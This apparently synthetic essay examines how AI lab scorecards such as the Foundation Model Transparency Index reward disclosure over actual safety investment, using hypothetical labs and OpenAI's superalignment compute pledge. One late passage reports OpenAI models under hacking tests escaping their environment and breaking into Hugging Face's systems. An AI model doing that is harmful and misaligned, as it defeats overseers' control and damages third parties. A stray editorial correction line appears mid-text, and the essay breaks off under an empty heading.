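# Rewarding disclosure versus rewarding the amount of safety investment in AI lab scorecards

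## How a lab that reveals a small safety team can outscore one that hides a larger one

An AI lab scorecard is a published rating of the companies that build advanced AI models. Its makers ask the same set of questions, called indicators, about every company, such as whether it tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release, protects whistleblowers, and publishes the size of its training data. They answer using whatever evidence they can find and combine the answers into a score or a letter grade.

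The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, scores how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

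The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they reveal. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on each company and gives it to a panel of outside experts to grade. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies across six domains, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

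Other scorecards are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies' written plans for handling severe risks, using weighted criteria such as whether a company has an internal audit function for AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government.

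Wan and colleagues name policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors as likely users of the FMTI. The Future of Life Institute lists the New York Times, the Financial Times and Nature among the outlets that covered the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades to a business technology audience as a question about vendor governance, and cautioned that they do not certify how safely a model performs. Probably few of these readers open the 125-page report behind the letter grade, so it matters a good deal what the grade combines.

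An outsider can count a company's safety papers or run its model against a benchmark, but can't see how many people the company pays to work on safety, or how much money and computing power it gives them, unless the company publishes the figures or somebody leaks them. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks for the approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff (two half-time workers count as one) on each safety research team. Of the five companies that returned the 2026 survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Companies also rarely disclose what they invest in cybersecurity to protect their model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), so the institute does not assess it.

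The supply of information is not obviously growing, either. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, the co-chairs write that frontier labs are disclosing less. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead to private rather than public disclosure. Regulators may then learn things that the public and scorecard makers do not.

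### Disclosure, level and share

*Disclosure* is whether, and in how much detail, a developer tells outsiders about something. *Level* is how much a developer devotes to safety, in people, money or computing power, whether or not outsiders know it. *Share* is the level divided by the developer's total for the same resource, for example safety researchers as a percentage of technical staff. By reporting "10+", Z.ai discloses a level, or at least a minimum, but outsiders would also need the size of its whole technical staff to calculate the share.

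The level and share of safety investment describe how a company uses its resources, while disclosure describes what it publishes. A company can therefore publish a small number or keep a large one private.

A published figure can also be false. A company that announces 120 safety researchers has still disclosed a figure, even if only 60 of them do safety research and the other 60 just have "safety" in their job titles. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it lists this as a significant limitation.

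Even an accurate headcount doesn't show how good a team's safety work is or what kind of work it does. Ten good researchers may well achieve more than fifty mediocre ones. Z.ai described its team's job as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). A headcount alone would not distinguish that from long-range research on how to control much more capable systems.

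The following example assumes that every published figure is true and that all the safety researchers are equally good, so any error in the scores comes from the scoring method.

### Three labs

Lab A has 8 safety researchers among 400 technical staff (2%) and publishes the figure. Lab B has 120 among 2,000 (6%) and Lab C has 3 among 400 (0.75%), but neither publishes anything.

A lab earns 5 points on the scorecard for publishing a figure. It earns 1 further point for each 2 percentage points of share, counting fractions, up to a maximum of 5, so full marks for share require 10% of technical staff. The scorers treat an undisclosed share as zero. For a lab that publishes, with its share in percentage points, this comes to

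score = 5 + min(5, share ÷ 2)

and a lab that publishes nothing gets 0.

| Lab | Safety researchers | Technical staff | Share | Publishes? | Score | Score if it published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 400 | 2% | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| B | 120 | 2,000 | 6% | No | 0 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 400 | 0.75% | No | 0 | 5.375 |

Lab B employs fifteen times as many safety researchers as Lab A, and three times the share, and finishes six points behind. Had B published its figure it would have won by two. This is an *inversion*: the developer with the lower level gets the higher score because it disclosed more. (B is ahead on both level and share, so the result does not hang on which of the two a reader thinks a scorecard ought to measure.)

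### Two causes, either of which is enough

The 5 points for publishing are a *disclosure credit*, which a lab gets for publishing a fact, whatever the fact is. This credit is the most obvious possible cause of the ranking. A lab with no safety researchers at all could publish that and get 5 points, putting it well ahead of B.

Even without the disclosure credit, A beats B by 1 to 0, because the *zero-for-silence rule* scores an undisclosed level as if it were zero. B has a 6% share, but the scorers enter 0%, so any lab with a published share above zero ranks ahead of it. A lab with a single safety researcher among 400 staff would score 0.125 and beat B. The disclosure credit widens A's lead from one point to six.

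We can also remove the other cause by supposing that the scorers know every lab's true share but still give 5 points for publishing. B would get 3 points for its 6%, and A would get 1 point for its 2% plus the 5, so A would win by 6 to 3. No real scorer would know a share that a lab had kept secret, but the case shows what the credit does by itself. The credit causes an inversion whenever it is larger than the difference between the labs' points for their shares, which here is 2. A credit of 1 point would have left B ahead by 3 to 2. Because 5 points is also the most a lab can earn for its share, a silent lab could at best tie with one that publishes, even if the scorers knew its share.

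| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit for publishing, silence scored as zero | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| No credit, silence scored as zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit for publishing, true shares known | 6 | 3 | 0.375 |
| No credit, true shares known | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |

Only the bottom row puts B first. Deleting the points for publishing moves a scorecard from the top row to the second, where A still leads. Going further means replacing the zero for silence with something else, such as an estimate of the missing share, or leaving the item ungraded.

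The second row has a real example. Wang and colleagues split eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, including whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it advances AI safety research. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found enough documentation from the company itself to show that it had kept that part of its promise, and 0 otherwise. Companies got no separate bonus for publishing, but one that disclosed nothing about an indicator got the same 0 as one that had failed to meet it.

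Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might be keeping a promise without giving any public evidence of it. They defend relying only on public evidence because the promises were high-profile and public, and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that this approach is fairer because "companies themselves control their scores". "Fairer" seems to me too strong a word for what the approach offers the reader.

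[Correction: delete the last sentence of the paragraph above, which came out garbled. The text continues from here.]

The fairness argument is a good reply to Lab B, which can gain 8 points at any time by releasing one number, without hiring anybody. But the argument doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether B has more safety researchers than A.

Model weight security shows how misleading such zeros can be. Eleven of the 16 companies, including IBM, scored 0% on that commitment, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies in the FMTI, again including IBM, disclosed measures against theft of their weights. They attributed the better result partly to new disclosures companies made for the index. The two scorecards cover different sets of companies and use somewhat different criteria, and some companies may have adopted new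 measures in between. Still, it would be rash to conclude from the earlier zeros that the eleven companies had no security.

### Labs B and C look the same

Lab B has forty times as many safety researchers as Lab C and eight times the share, but both score 0. B could dismiss 117 of its 120 researchers and still score 0. A lab that discloses nothing gets the same score whatever its level of safety investment.

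The Future of Life Institute describes the same difficulty in its own index. Companies control what they disclose, so the institute's staff find it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributes the gap between the leading companies and the rest to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety processes and uneven use of robust evaluations. Limited disclosure concerns openness and uneven evaluation concerns conduct, but weak evidence of safety processes could reflect either.

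The Future of Life Institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not return the 2026 survey, and recommends that the company build a substantial one. That is the right advice if xAI resembles Lab C, but if it resembles Lab B, it already has the team and just hasn't published the number. The unanswered survey can't show which lab xAI resembles, though other evidence, such as press reports or the near absence of safety papers, might.

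## What a point in the Foundation Model Transparency Index means

xAI's joint last place in the latest FMTI, from December 2025, is no better a guide to the size of its safety team. A company earns a point in the FMTI by publishing a particular piece of information in enough detail to meet a written standard, and none of the 100 points depends on how many people it assigns to safety or how much it spends on them.

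The index's 100 indicators fall into three domains. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build a model ("upstream"), 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people are using it ("downstream"). A company gets one point or zero for each indicator, and its score is the sum.

### Scoring one indicator

The indicator on internal compute allocation (how a developer divides up its computing power) is more closely related to safety investment than most. The *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the university centre that runs the index, shows how IBM earned the point.

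The Foundation Model Transparency Index defines its compute allocation indicator as "How is compute allocated across the teams building and working to release the model?" To satisfy it, a company should give the compute allocated to each team involved in training the model, to at least one significant figure. If it has no clear division between teams, it can estimate from the past year's use. An invented example of a good answer gives 15% to safety, 60% to pre-training (the long first stage, on a huge body of data), 15% to post-training (the later stages that shape the model's behaviour) and 5% to infrastructure and reliability. Those figures add up to 95%, so the example is useful only as a guide to format.

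To gather evidence for the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, agreed to write their own reports. The companies had four weeks, with up to two more on request. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, by searching company websites, technical papers, code repositories and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent run the same search. For five of the six companies, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed more often than it missed information they had found. Only official company communications counted, so a newspaper story about how a lab divides its compute would not have earned the lab the point.

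IBM reported 37% for data mixture (working out which data to train on), 17% for hyperparameter tuning (trying out training settings), 16% each for pre-training and post-training, and 14% for miscellaneous work. It got the point, with a one-line justification that the allocation was clear. Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and resolved the rest by discussion.

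Companies then saw their draft scores and had a week to respond, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. They could correct mistakes or publish new information. The average company clarified or updated its answers on about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points, while AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The average gain was roughly the gap between the final scores of Google, in fifth place, and Meta, in ninth.

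IBM's breakdown has no line for safety. Its safety work may be counted under post-training, which includes training on human preferences, or under miscellaneous, or it may have used very little compute. IBM gets the point in each case, and would also have got it if the breakdown had listed safety at 15% or 0.1%.

### Large and small numbers earn the same point

The other compute indicators work the same way. IBM reported that the final training run of its Granite 3.0 8B model took 5.66 × 10²³ floating-point operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. The figure in the researchers' example for that indicator is nearly ninety times as large. A company gets one point for either figure if it explains how it arrived at it.

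A company can miss a point that a rival earns with much less computing. Meta reported 7.38 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 4, about nine times what IBM reported for Granite 3.0 8B. But Meta didn't give the number of chips, although it had in 2024, and under the notes on the hardware indicator, a company gets no point without that number. IBM met the standard by reporting that it used 768 chips.

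Developers earn no extra points for disclosing more detail than the standard requires. In 2024, AI21 Labs listed its training hardware as 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. A year later, it gave a total of about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40 between the two makers. Wan and colleagues cite the later answer as less precise, with no change to the score.

Data labour, the work of people whom developers pay to write or label training data, is the clearest case. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) was the first edition to ask companies to submit reports; the previous year's edition relied on public information. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues name data labour as one of three areas where these new disclosures clustered, because several companies clarified that they used no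 human labour to create training data.

Those companies did not have to change how they made their data, and they employed no annotators before or after disclosing this. Before the disclosure, an outsider could not have distinguished them from companies that employed thousands of annotators without disclosing it.

In 2025 IBM earned three points with a single statement that it had acquired no new human-generated data. The three indicators cover the sources of such data, the instructions that workers receive, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. A company that does hire annotators has to give these details, but the notes don't set a minimum wage. The example answer includes contractors in Kenya who are paid 15,000 shillings a month. A company can also earn the third point by disclosing that it doesn't know how its data workers are treated.

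These rules are mostly reasonable for judging disclosure, since somebody who wants to know whether IBM paid people to write Granite's training data can now find out. They would be bizarre rules for judging conduct. Giving zero for silence is also harmless in the FMTI, because a company that has published nothing on a subject has disclosed nothing about it. The same rule misrepresented Lab B because that scorecard was supposed to describe the lab's safety staff.

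A few indicators, though, require a company to do something as well as disclose it. Mistral, the French developer, reported that its Medium 3 model has closed weights and got no point for open weights, because that point goes only to companies that release them. The indicator on risk evaluation requires a company to test its model before release and publish the results alongside it. By contrast, a company can get the point for researcher credits (free use of a model for outside researchers) by disclosing that it offers none. Readers therefore need an indicator's notes as well as its name to know whether a point reflects a practice or only disclosure.

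### Which resources the index covers

Twenty of the 34 upstream indicators are about data: where it came from, how the company processed it, how much there was, and which languages and subjects it covered. Nine are about compute: its internal allocation, the amount used in the final training run, the amount including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, the provider, and the energy, carbon and water. Three cover the stages of training, the objective of each stage, and the release of training code. The last two, both new in 2025, are the organization chart and the cost of building the model.

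No indicator requires a company to publish how many safety staff it has or how large its safety budget is. Information about safety resources can appear in three places, and the company chooses the categories in each.

Compute allocation is one of the index's indicators. The example answer includes "safety" as a category, but neither the definition nor the notes require it. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek all earned this point.

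Model cost is another indicator. IBM put the cost of Granite 3 8B at $10 million, with $4 million spent on data processing and $2 million each on hyperparameter searches, the final pre-training run, and post-training. Writer, which sells models to businesses, reported $7–8 million, mostly for compute. Neither disclosure lists safety spending, and neither does the researchers' example, a hypothetical $200 million model with separate lines for data, personnel and compute.

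The organization chart is the most promising indicator. To earn the point, a company must publish the structure of the team developing the model and each part's headcount or share of the total. The researchers' example has 24 people under a managing director for safety, in a team of 63, though the groups listed add up to 71. In the Stanford CRFM report, IBM reports that 26% of its model team works under a model safety director. The same share works on data and tools, and 37% work on what IBM calls advanced language-model technologies and applications.

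Published safety shares are rare, and IBM's is useful. However, it covers only the team that builds one family of models, not all of IBM's technical staff. The notes also allow companies to report proportions, so the figure doesn't show how many people work on safety. A share of 26% could mean five safety staff in a team of 19 or 50 in a team of 190. IBM would have earned the same point for reporting 2%. As the notes are worded, a company with no safety team could also earn the point by publishing a complete chart that doesn't include one.

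Only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earned the organization chart point. The developers whose safety teams attract the most public interest, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published no chart that met the standard.

Many indicators elsewhere in the index concern safety. They cover the risks a company considered, its tests for them, its mitigations, its measures against model theft, the thresholds at which it would withhold a release, and its protections for whistleblowers. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at the time: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. This information is useful and has some bearing on investment, since somebody has to do the testing, but a company earns the same point whether five people did it or fifty.

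The AI Agent Index, a separate academic project, applies a similar approach to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. It records what developers have published about each agent, including any safety policies and evaluations. It therefore also measures safety disclosure, and its blank entries are as ambiguous as the silence of Labs B and C.

### The 2025 scores

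The total scores below come from Wan and colleagues and from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The other two columns show the percentages that Wan and colleagues give for groups of indicators, converted into points.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Compute (of 9) | Risks and mitigations (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 | 9 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 9 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 2 | 6 |
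| Anthropic | 46 | 0 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0 |

The first column does not rank companies by safety investment, or even by openness about safety. Writer finishes 26 points ahead of Anthropic overall but three points behind it on the ten indicators about risks and mitigations. Most of IBM's lead over Anthropic comes from the upstream domain, where points are largely for disclosing facts about data and computing. IBM scored all 34 points there, and Anthropic scored at most three.

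The compute column shows that a company can use a resource heavily while disclosing little about it, though the resource here is not safety staff. OpenAI and Anthropic score zero in that column, even though both need compute to train their models. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models that used the most compute, by estimates from the research group Epoch AI, disclose the least about it. Google told the researchers that exact figures could help competitors and bad actors work out its approach. Anthropic replied on 27 of the 100 indicators that the information is proprietary.

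If companies that use more compute tend to disclose less about it, a reader can't assume that companies with more safety staff disclose more about them. They might, because a company with a large safety team has less reason to hide the team's size than a company with a secret training method has to hide the method. But that would need separate evidence, and the FMTI provides almost none, because only three companies published a chart.

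A company's total also depends on who wrote its report. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the researchers wrote. Part of the gap probably reflects how willing companies are to disclose, since those that decline to fill in a long questionnaire may well be secretive in general. But a company writing its own report can also publish facts that no search would have found. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. Anthropic, whose report the researchers wrote, might have scored higher with the same staff and models if it had written its own.

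A company's customers also affect its score. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their high scores. Businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they want to know what went into it. IBM advertises Granite's security and governance. A company that earns its money from consumer subscriptions faces less pressure to disclose, whatever the size of its safety team.

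Five of the companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. All five scored in the middle, between 31 and 46 points. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They infer that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little to gain from an outstanding one. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except on two indicators, which concern a bug bounty and the deletion of user data. This is good evidence that Anthropic was more open than OpenAI in 2025, but it doesn't show which company had more safety researchers.

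### EleutherAI's criticism and the 2025 redesign

The index's creators acknowledge the limitations of transparency in a section of their 2023 paper, which EleutherAI, a research group that builds and releases open models, quotes at length. "Transparency does not equate to responsibility," the creators write, and organizations often keep bad practices unless the public or governments press them to change. They also warn that companies can use openness to deflect scrutiny or treat it as a game, and that disclosure can conflict with privacy and trade secrets. In the 2025 paper, Wan and colleagues call transparency an instrumental good, meaning it is valuable for what it helps people achieve.

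In October 2023, Nathan Lambert and three colleagues complained in a piece for EleutherAI that the researchers had listed these dangers and then failed to avoid them. They argued that adding up 100 points gave companies a target that anybody with enough staff could hit by producing documents. Each of 82 indicators had already been met by at least one company, so a developer could score 82 just by copying what others did. EleutherAI called this mostly a "pay-to-win game".

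The critics also argued that the index measured the wrong kind of transparency. Researchers usually call a project transparent if they can access its data, model and evaluation methods. GPT-4 scored 48 in the 2023 index, including half the available points for training methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built GPT-4. EleutherAI counted three points in total for access to a model's weights and training data. The index's researchers replied in correspondence that a developer releasing its weights scored on six indicators. EleutherAI found that GPT-4 had scored on five of those six, although OpenAI had not released its weights.

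EleutherAI was not neutral. The critique centres on BLOOM-Z, an open model from a large research collaboration, and its authors had worked on that project or belonged to institutions that had. They rescored BLOOM-Z at 85, in an edition of the index where no developer had scored above 54. But some of the errors they list are specific and easy to check. For instance, the index marked BLOOM-Z down for not disclosing who owned its computing hardware, although that information is in the model's paper.

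A developer can lose points in the index for not saying that it doesn't do something. EleutherAI objected that BLOOM-Z lost seven of ten points on indicators about the handling of user data, though it was a research release and its makers collected none. The index's researchers answered that they would award the points to any developer that disclosed that it did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect a research project to deny in advance everything that somebody might one day suspect. The same rule helped the companies that gained credit in 2024 by disclosing that they used no human labour.

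EleutherAI also objected to counting pages about possible harms as transparency, arguing that a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The comparison seems fair for a general essay on risk, but not for test results. An outsider who reads that a model helped with a dangerous task in a certain proportion of trials learns something about that model that perhaps only the developer knew.

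For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and left nine unchanged. Several of the changes match EleutherAI's demands. A company used to earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for. It must release the code and prompts for an evaluation to claim that outsiders can reproduce it. Wan and colleagues also removed the indicator on government inquiries, which EleutherAI had called unfair to developers that had never received one. Developers that rent their computers can now earn the energy point by explaining which information they lack and why, though Wan and colleagues credit conversations with companies for that change. They thank Lambert, the critique's first author, for reviewing the new indicators.

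The new standards seem to have dealt with the GPT-4 problem. OpenAI's o3 earned no points for basic model information or for compute, and OpenAI's total fell to 35.

In another respect, the researchers moved further from what EleutherAI wanted. The critics had said that the index really evaluates corporations and should be described that way if that was the intention. Wan and colleagues now describe it as a measure of AI companies' transparency, leave out academic and non-profit developers, and have added indicators about the companies. That choice is why the index includes the organization chart, the one place where a safety headcount might appear.

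Gaming is still a concern. Wan and colleagues gave companies example answers for the first time in 2025, and they report that IBM, which received the highest score in the index's history, copied the format of those examples in almost every disclosure. But IBM did provide real information: the cost of its model, the proportion of its team that works on safety, and the names of its data suppliers, which no other company gave. Its report is much better than the documents EleutherAI had predicted, which would "almost certainly provide little value to anyone".

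## What counts as the amount of safety investment

Scorers who wanted to reward the amount of safety investment could make little use of IBM's 26%. They would need to know the missing headcount, what work the safety staff do, and whether the figure describes last year's staff or a hiring plan.

A workable definition of the amount of safety investment specifies a resource, a kind of work and a period. For staff, it could be the average number of full-time equivalent technical staff who worked during the past year on preventing severe harm from AI models. This would include alignment research (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring of models in use, but exclude lobbyists and most content moderators. An engineer who split her year evenly between jailbreak defences and making the model faster would count as half a person. Other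 boundaries are defensible, but using the same one for every company matters more than where it falls. For compute, the equivalent measure is the chip-hours that safety work used, not those a manager set aside for it.

### Level, share and adequacy

Suppose Lab D has 100 safety researchers among 5,000 technical staff, and Lab E has 10 among 100. D has ten times as many safety researchers, but they make up only 2% of its technical staff, compared with 10% at E. Both labs publish everything, so more disclosure would not show which invests more in safety.

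*Adequacy* is the level compared with what a developer would need to keep the risk from its models acceptably low. Suppose D builds one of the most capable models in the world and would need 400 safety researchers, while E builds somewhat weaker models and would need 50. Lab F makes a small translation model, and its six researchers are plenty for that.

| Lab | Safety researchers | Technical staff | Share | Researchers needed | Adequacy |
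| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 100 | 5,000 | 2% | 400 | 25% |
| E | 10 | 100 | 10% | 50 | 20% |
| F | 6 | 200 | 3% | 6 | 100% |

Each lab comes first on one measure and last on another.

The case for grading the level is that safety problems take a certain amount of work, however small the company doing it. Ten researchers at E can't run as many experiments as a hundred at D. If the labs publish their findings, the benefit to other developers also depends on the amount of research, not on the percentage of staff who did it. But grading the level favours big companies, including one that gives its safety team low priority.

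Share corrects for company size and shows what a company chooses to do with its resources, but it can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an unsigned article, put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March 2026, with plans for 8,000 by the end of the year. With that growth, a safety team that stayed at 200 people would fall from 4.4% of the company to 2.5%. The fall would mean little if the new employees were mostly salespeople, but much more if they were mostly researchers making models more capable. This is a reason to divide by technical staff rather than by all employees.

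People exposed to the risk care whether a lab's safety investment is adequate, and that can change while the staff stays the same. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's own safety framework. A safety team that was big enough for the previous model may not be big enough for Astra.

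Nobody knows how many researchers a developer needs, so the 400 in the table is invented and any real figure would be a guess. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. If they are right, the company ranked first by level or share could still invest far too little, but neither source gives a number to grade against.

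Adequacy does help in choosing between level and share. Two labs that build equally dangerous models need roughly the same amount of safety work, so ranking them by level also ranks them by adequacy. Ranking by share would do the same only if the need for safety work grew in proportion to company size. For frontier developers, the need probably depends more on what the model can do than on how many people the company employs. A grade for safety investment should therefore be based on the level, compared among developers of similarly capable models, with the share reported beside it as evidence of priorities.

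### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The amount of safety investment is a company's actual spending, meaning what its safety teams use. It is not the planned spending in the company's internal budget or the spending the company announces to the public.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team to work out how to make AI systems that are much smarter than humans follow human intent. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

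The words "to date" limit OpenAI's promise to a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. They were easy to miss. For example, the South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include later purchases.

OpenAI also did not specify a schedule for providing the compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. To see how much these schedules differ, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, used 100 in the following year, and doubled its use every year after that.

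| Year | Total use | 20% each year | 5% a year | Most in the last year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 800 | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| Share of four-year use | | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

With growth like that, even the most generous reading gives safety about a twentieth of the company's computing over the four years.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its members. The team had about 25 people, roughly 3% of the company based on The Information's 2023 headcount figure of 770. A scorer who looked at staff would have judged OpenAI's safety investment very differently from one who looked at the compute pledge.

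Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed each quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity. Five said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said the team had faced it from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

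A small allocation in the first ten months would not have broken the promise if OpenAI had intended to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. But refusing extra chips to a team that had used so little of its allowance is odd, and the team could not receive the rest after OpenAI disbanded it.

OpenAI's better defence is that its pledge was never to one team. The 2023 announcement called the Superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet" but also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. The work also continued after the team ended. Holmes noted in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company moved the researchers into its wider research arm, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

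That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate the pledged 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the true percentage was, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years. He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company.

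"Safety-related research" is much broader than what the original promise covered. In 2023, OpenAI pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment and said its work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT was in addition to the new team's work. Counting that other work towards the 20% makes the target far easier to meet.

OpenAI may have spent a fifth of its July 2023 compute on safety work of some kind, but outsiders can't tell. On Kahn's evidence, the Superalignment team got far less than that. A scorecard that credited the team with 20% in late 2023 would have rewarded OpenAI for an amount the team never received. The error would have been harder to correct if the scorecard, like the FMTI, had accepted only official company communications as evidence, because OpenAI's announcement would have counted and Kahn's sources would not.

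Information about OpenAI's safety resources since then is incomplete. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) had left by August 2024. Intelligibberish reports that in February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team after 16 months and reassigned the members. Neither event shows the total resources OpenAI devotes to safety, since a company can hire replacements or move the work elsewhere.

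In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work. In August, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers. If it covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add about 2% to the company's total. The monitoring is also a safeguard for current systems rather than the superintelligence research OpenAI promised in 2023, so a scorer should not treat it as fulfilling that pledge.

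OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It gave up this time for safety, but a count of safety staff or chip-hours would not include it.

### Counting safety staff from outside

Scorers can use outside estimates of safety investment instead of relying on what a developer announces. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) gives what Olson calls a rough estimate of safety staffing and concludes that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's unsigned summary of the Bloomberg column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

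Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures come from the same count, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 safety staff between them.

According to Mentat, the counting method is undisclosed and the category of safety roles is undefined. A count that includes alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, trust-and-safety staff and policy staff could be several times as large as a count of alignment researchers alone. The share also uses all employees as its denominator. If half of the 11,000 employees were technical staff, and all 373 safety workers were among them, safety workers would make up 6.8% of technical staff.

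The estimate is still good enough for some comparisons. If it overstated OpenAI's safety staff fourfold and understated xAI's fourfold, OpenAI would have 50 and xAI between 8 and 12, so OpenAI would still be well ahead. The same errors could easily reverse the order of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The estimate of two or three people at xAI also helps in interpreting the company's unanswered survey, because it makes xAI look much more like Lab C, with three safety researchers, than like Lab B, with 120. The figure is second-hand and the method unknown, so it is a reason to lean towards that explanation and keep looking for evidence, but it doesn't justify entering "3" in a scorecard.

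A more careful outsider could list a lab's safety staff by name, using bylines on safety papers, team web pages and professional profiles, and publish the rules for including somebody. The list would miss engineers who never publish and include some people who no longer work on safety there, but other researchers could check and correct it. Counting papers instead of people would be misleading. Companies have commercial reasons to hold back research that makes their models more capable, so safety can make up a larger share of their publications than of their staff.

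### Inputs and results

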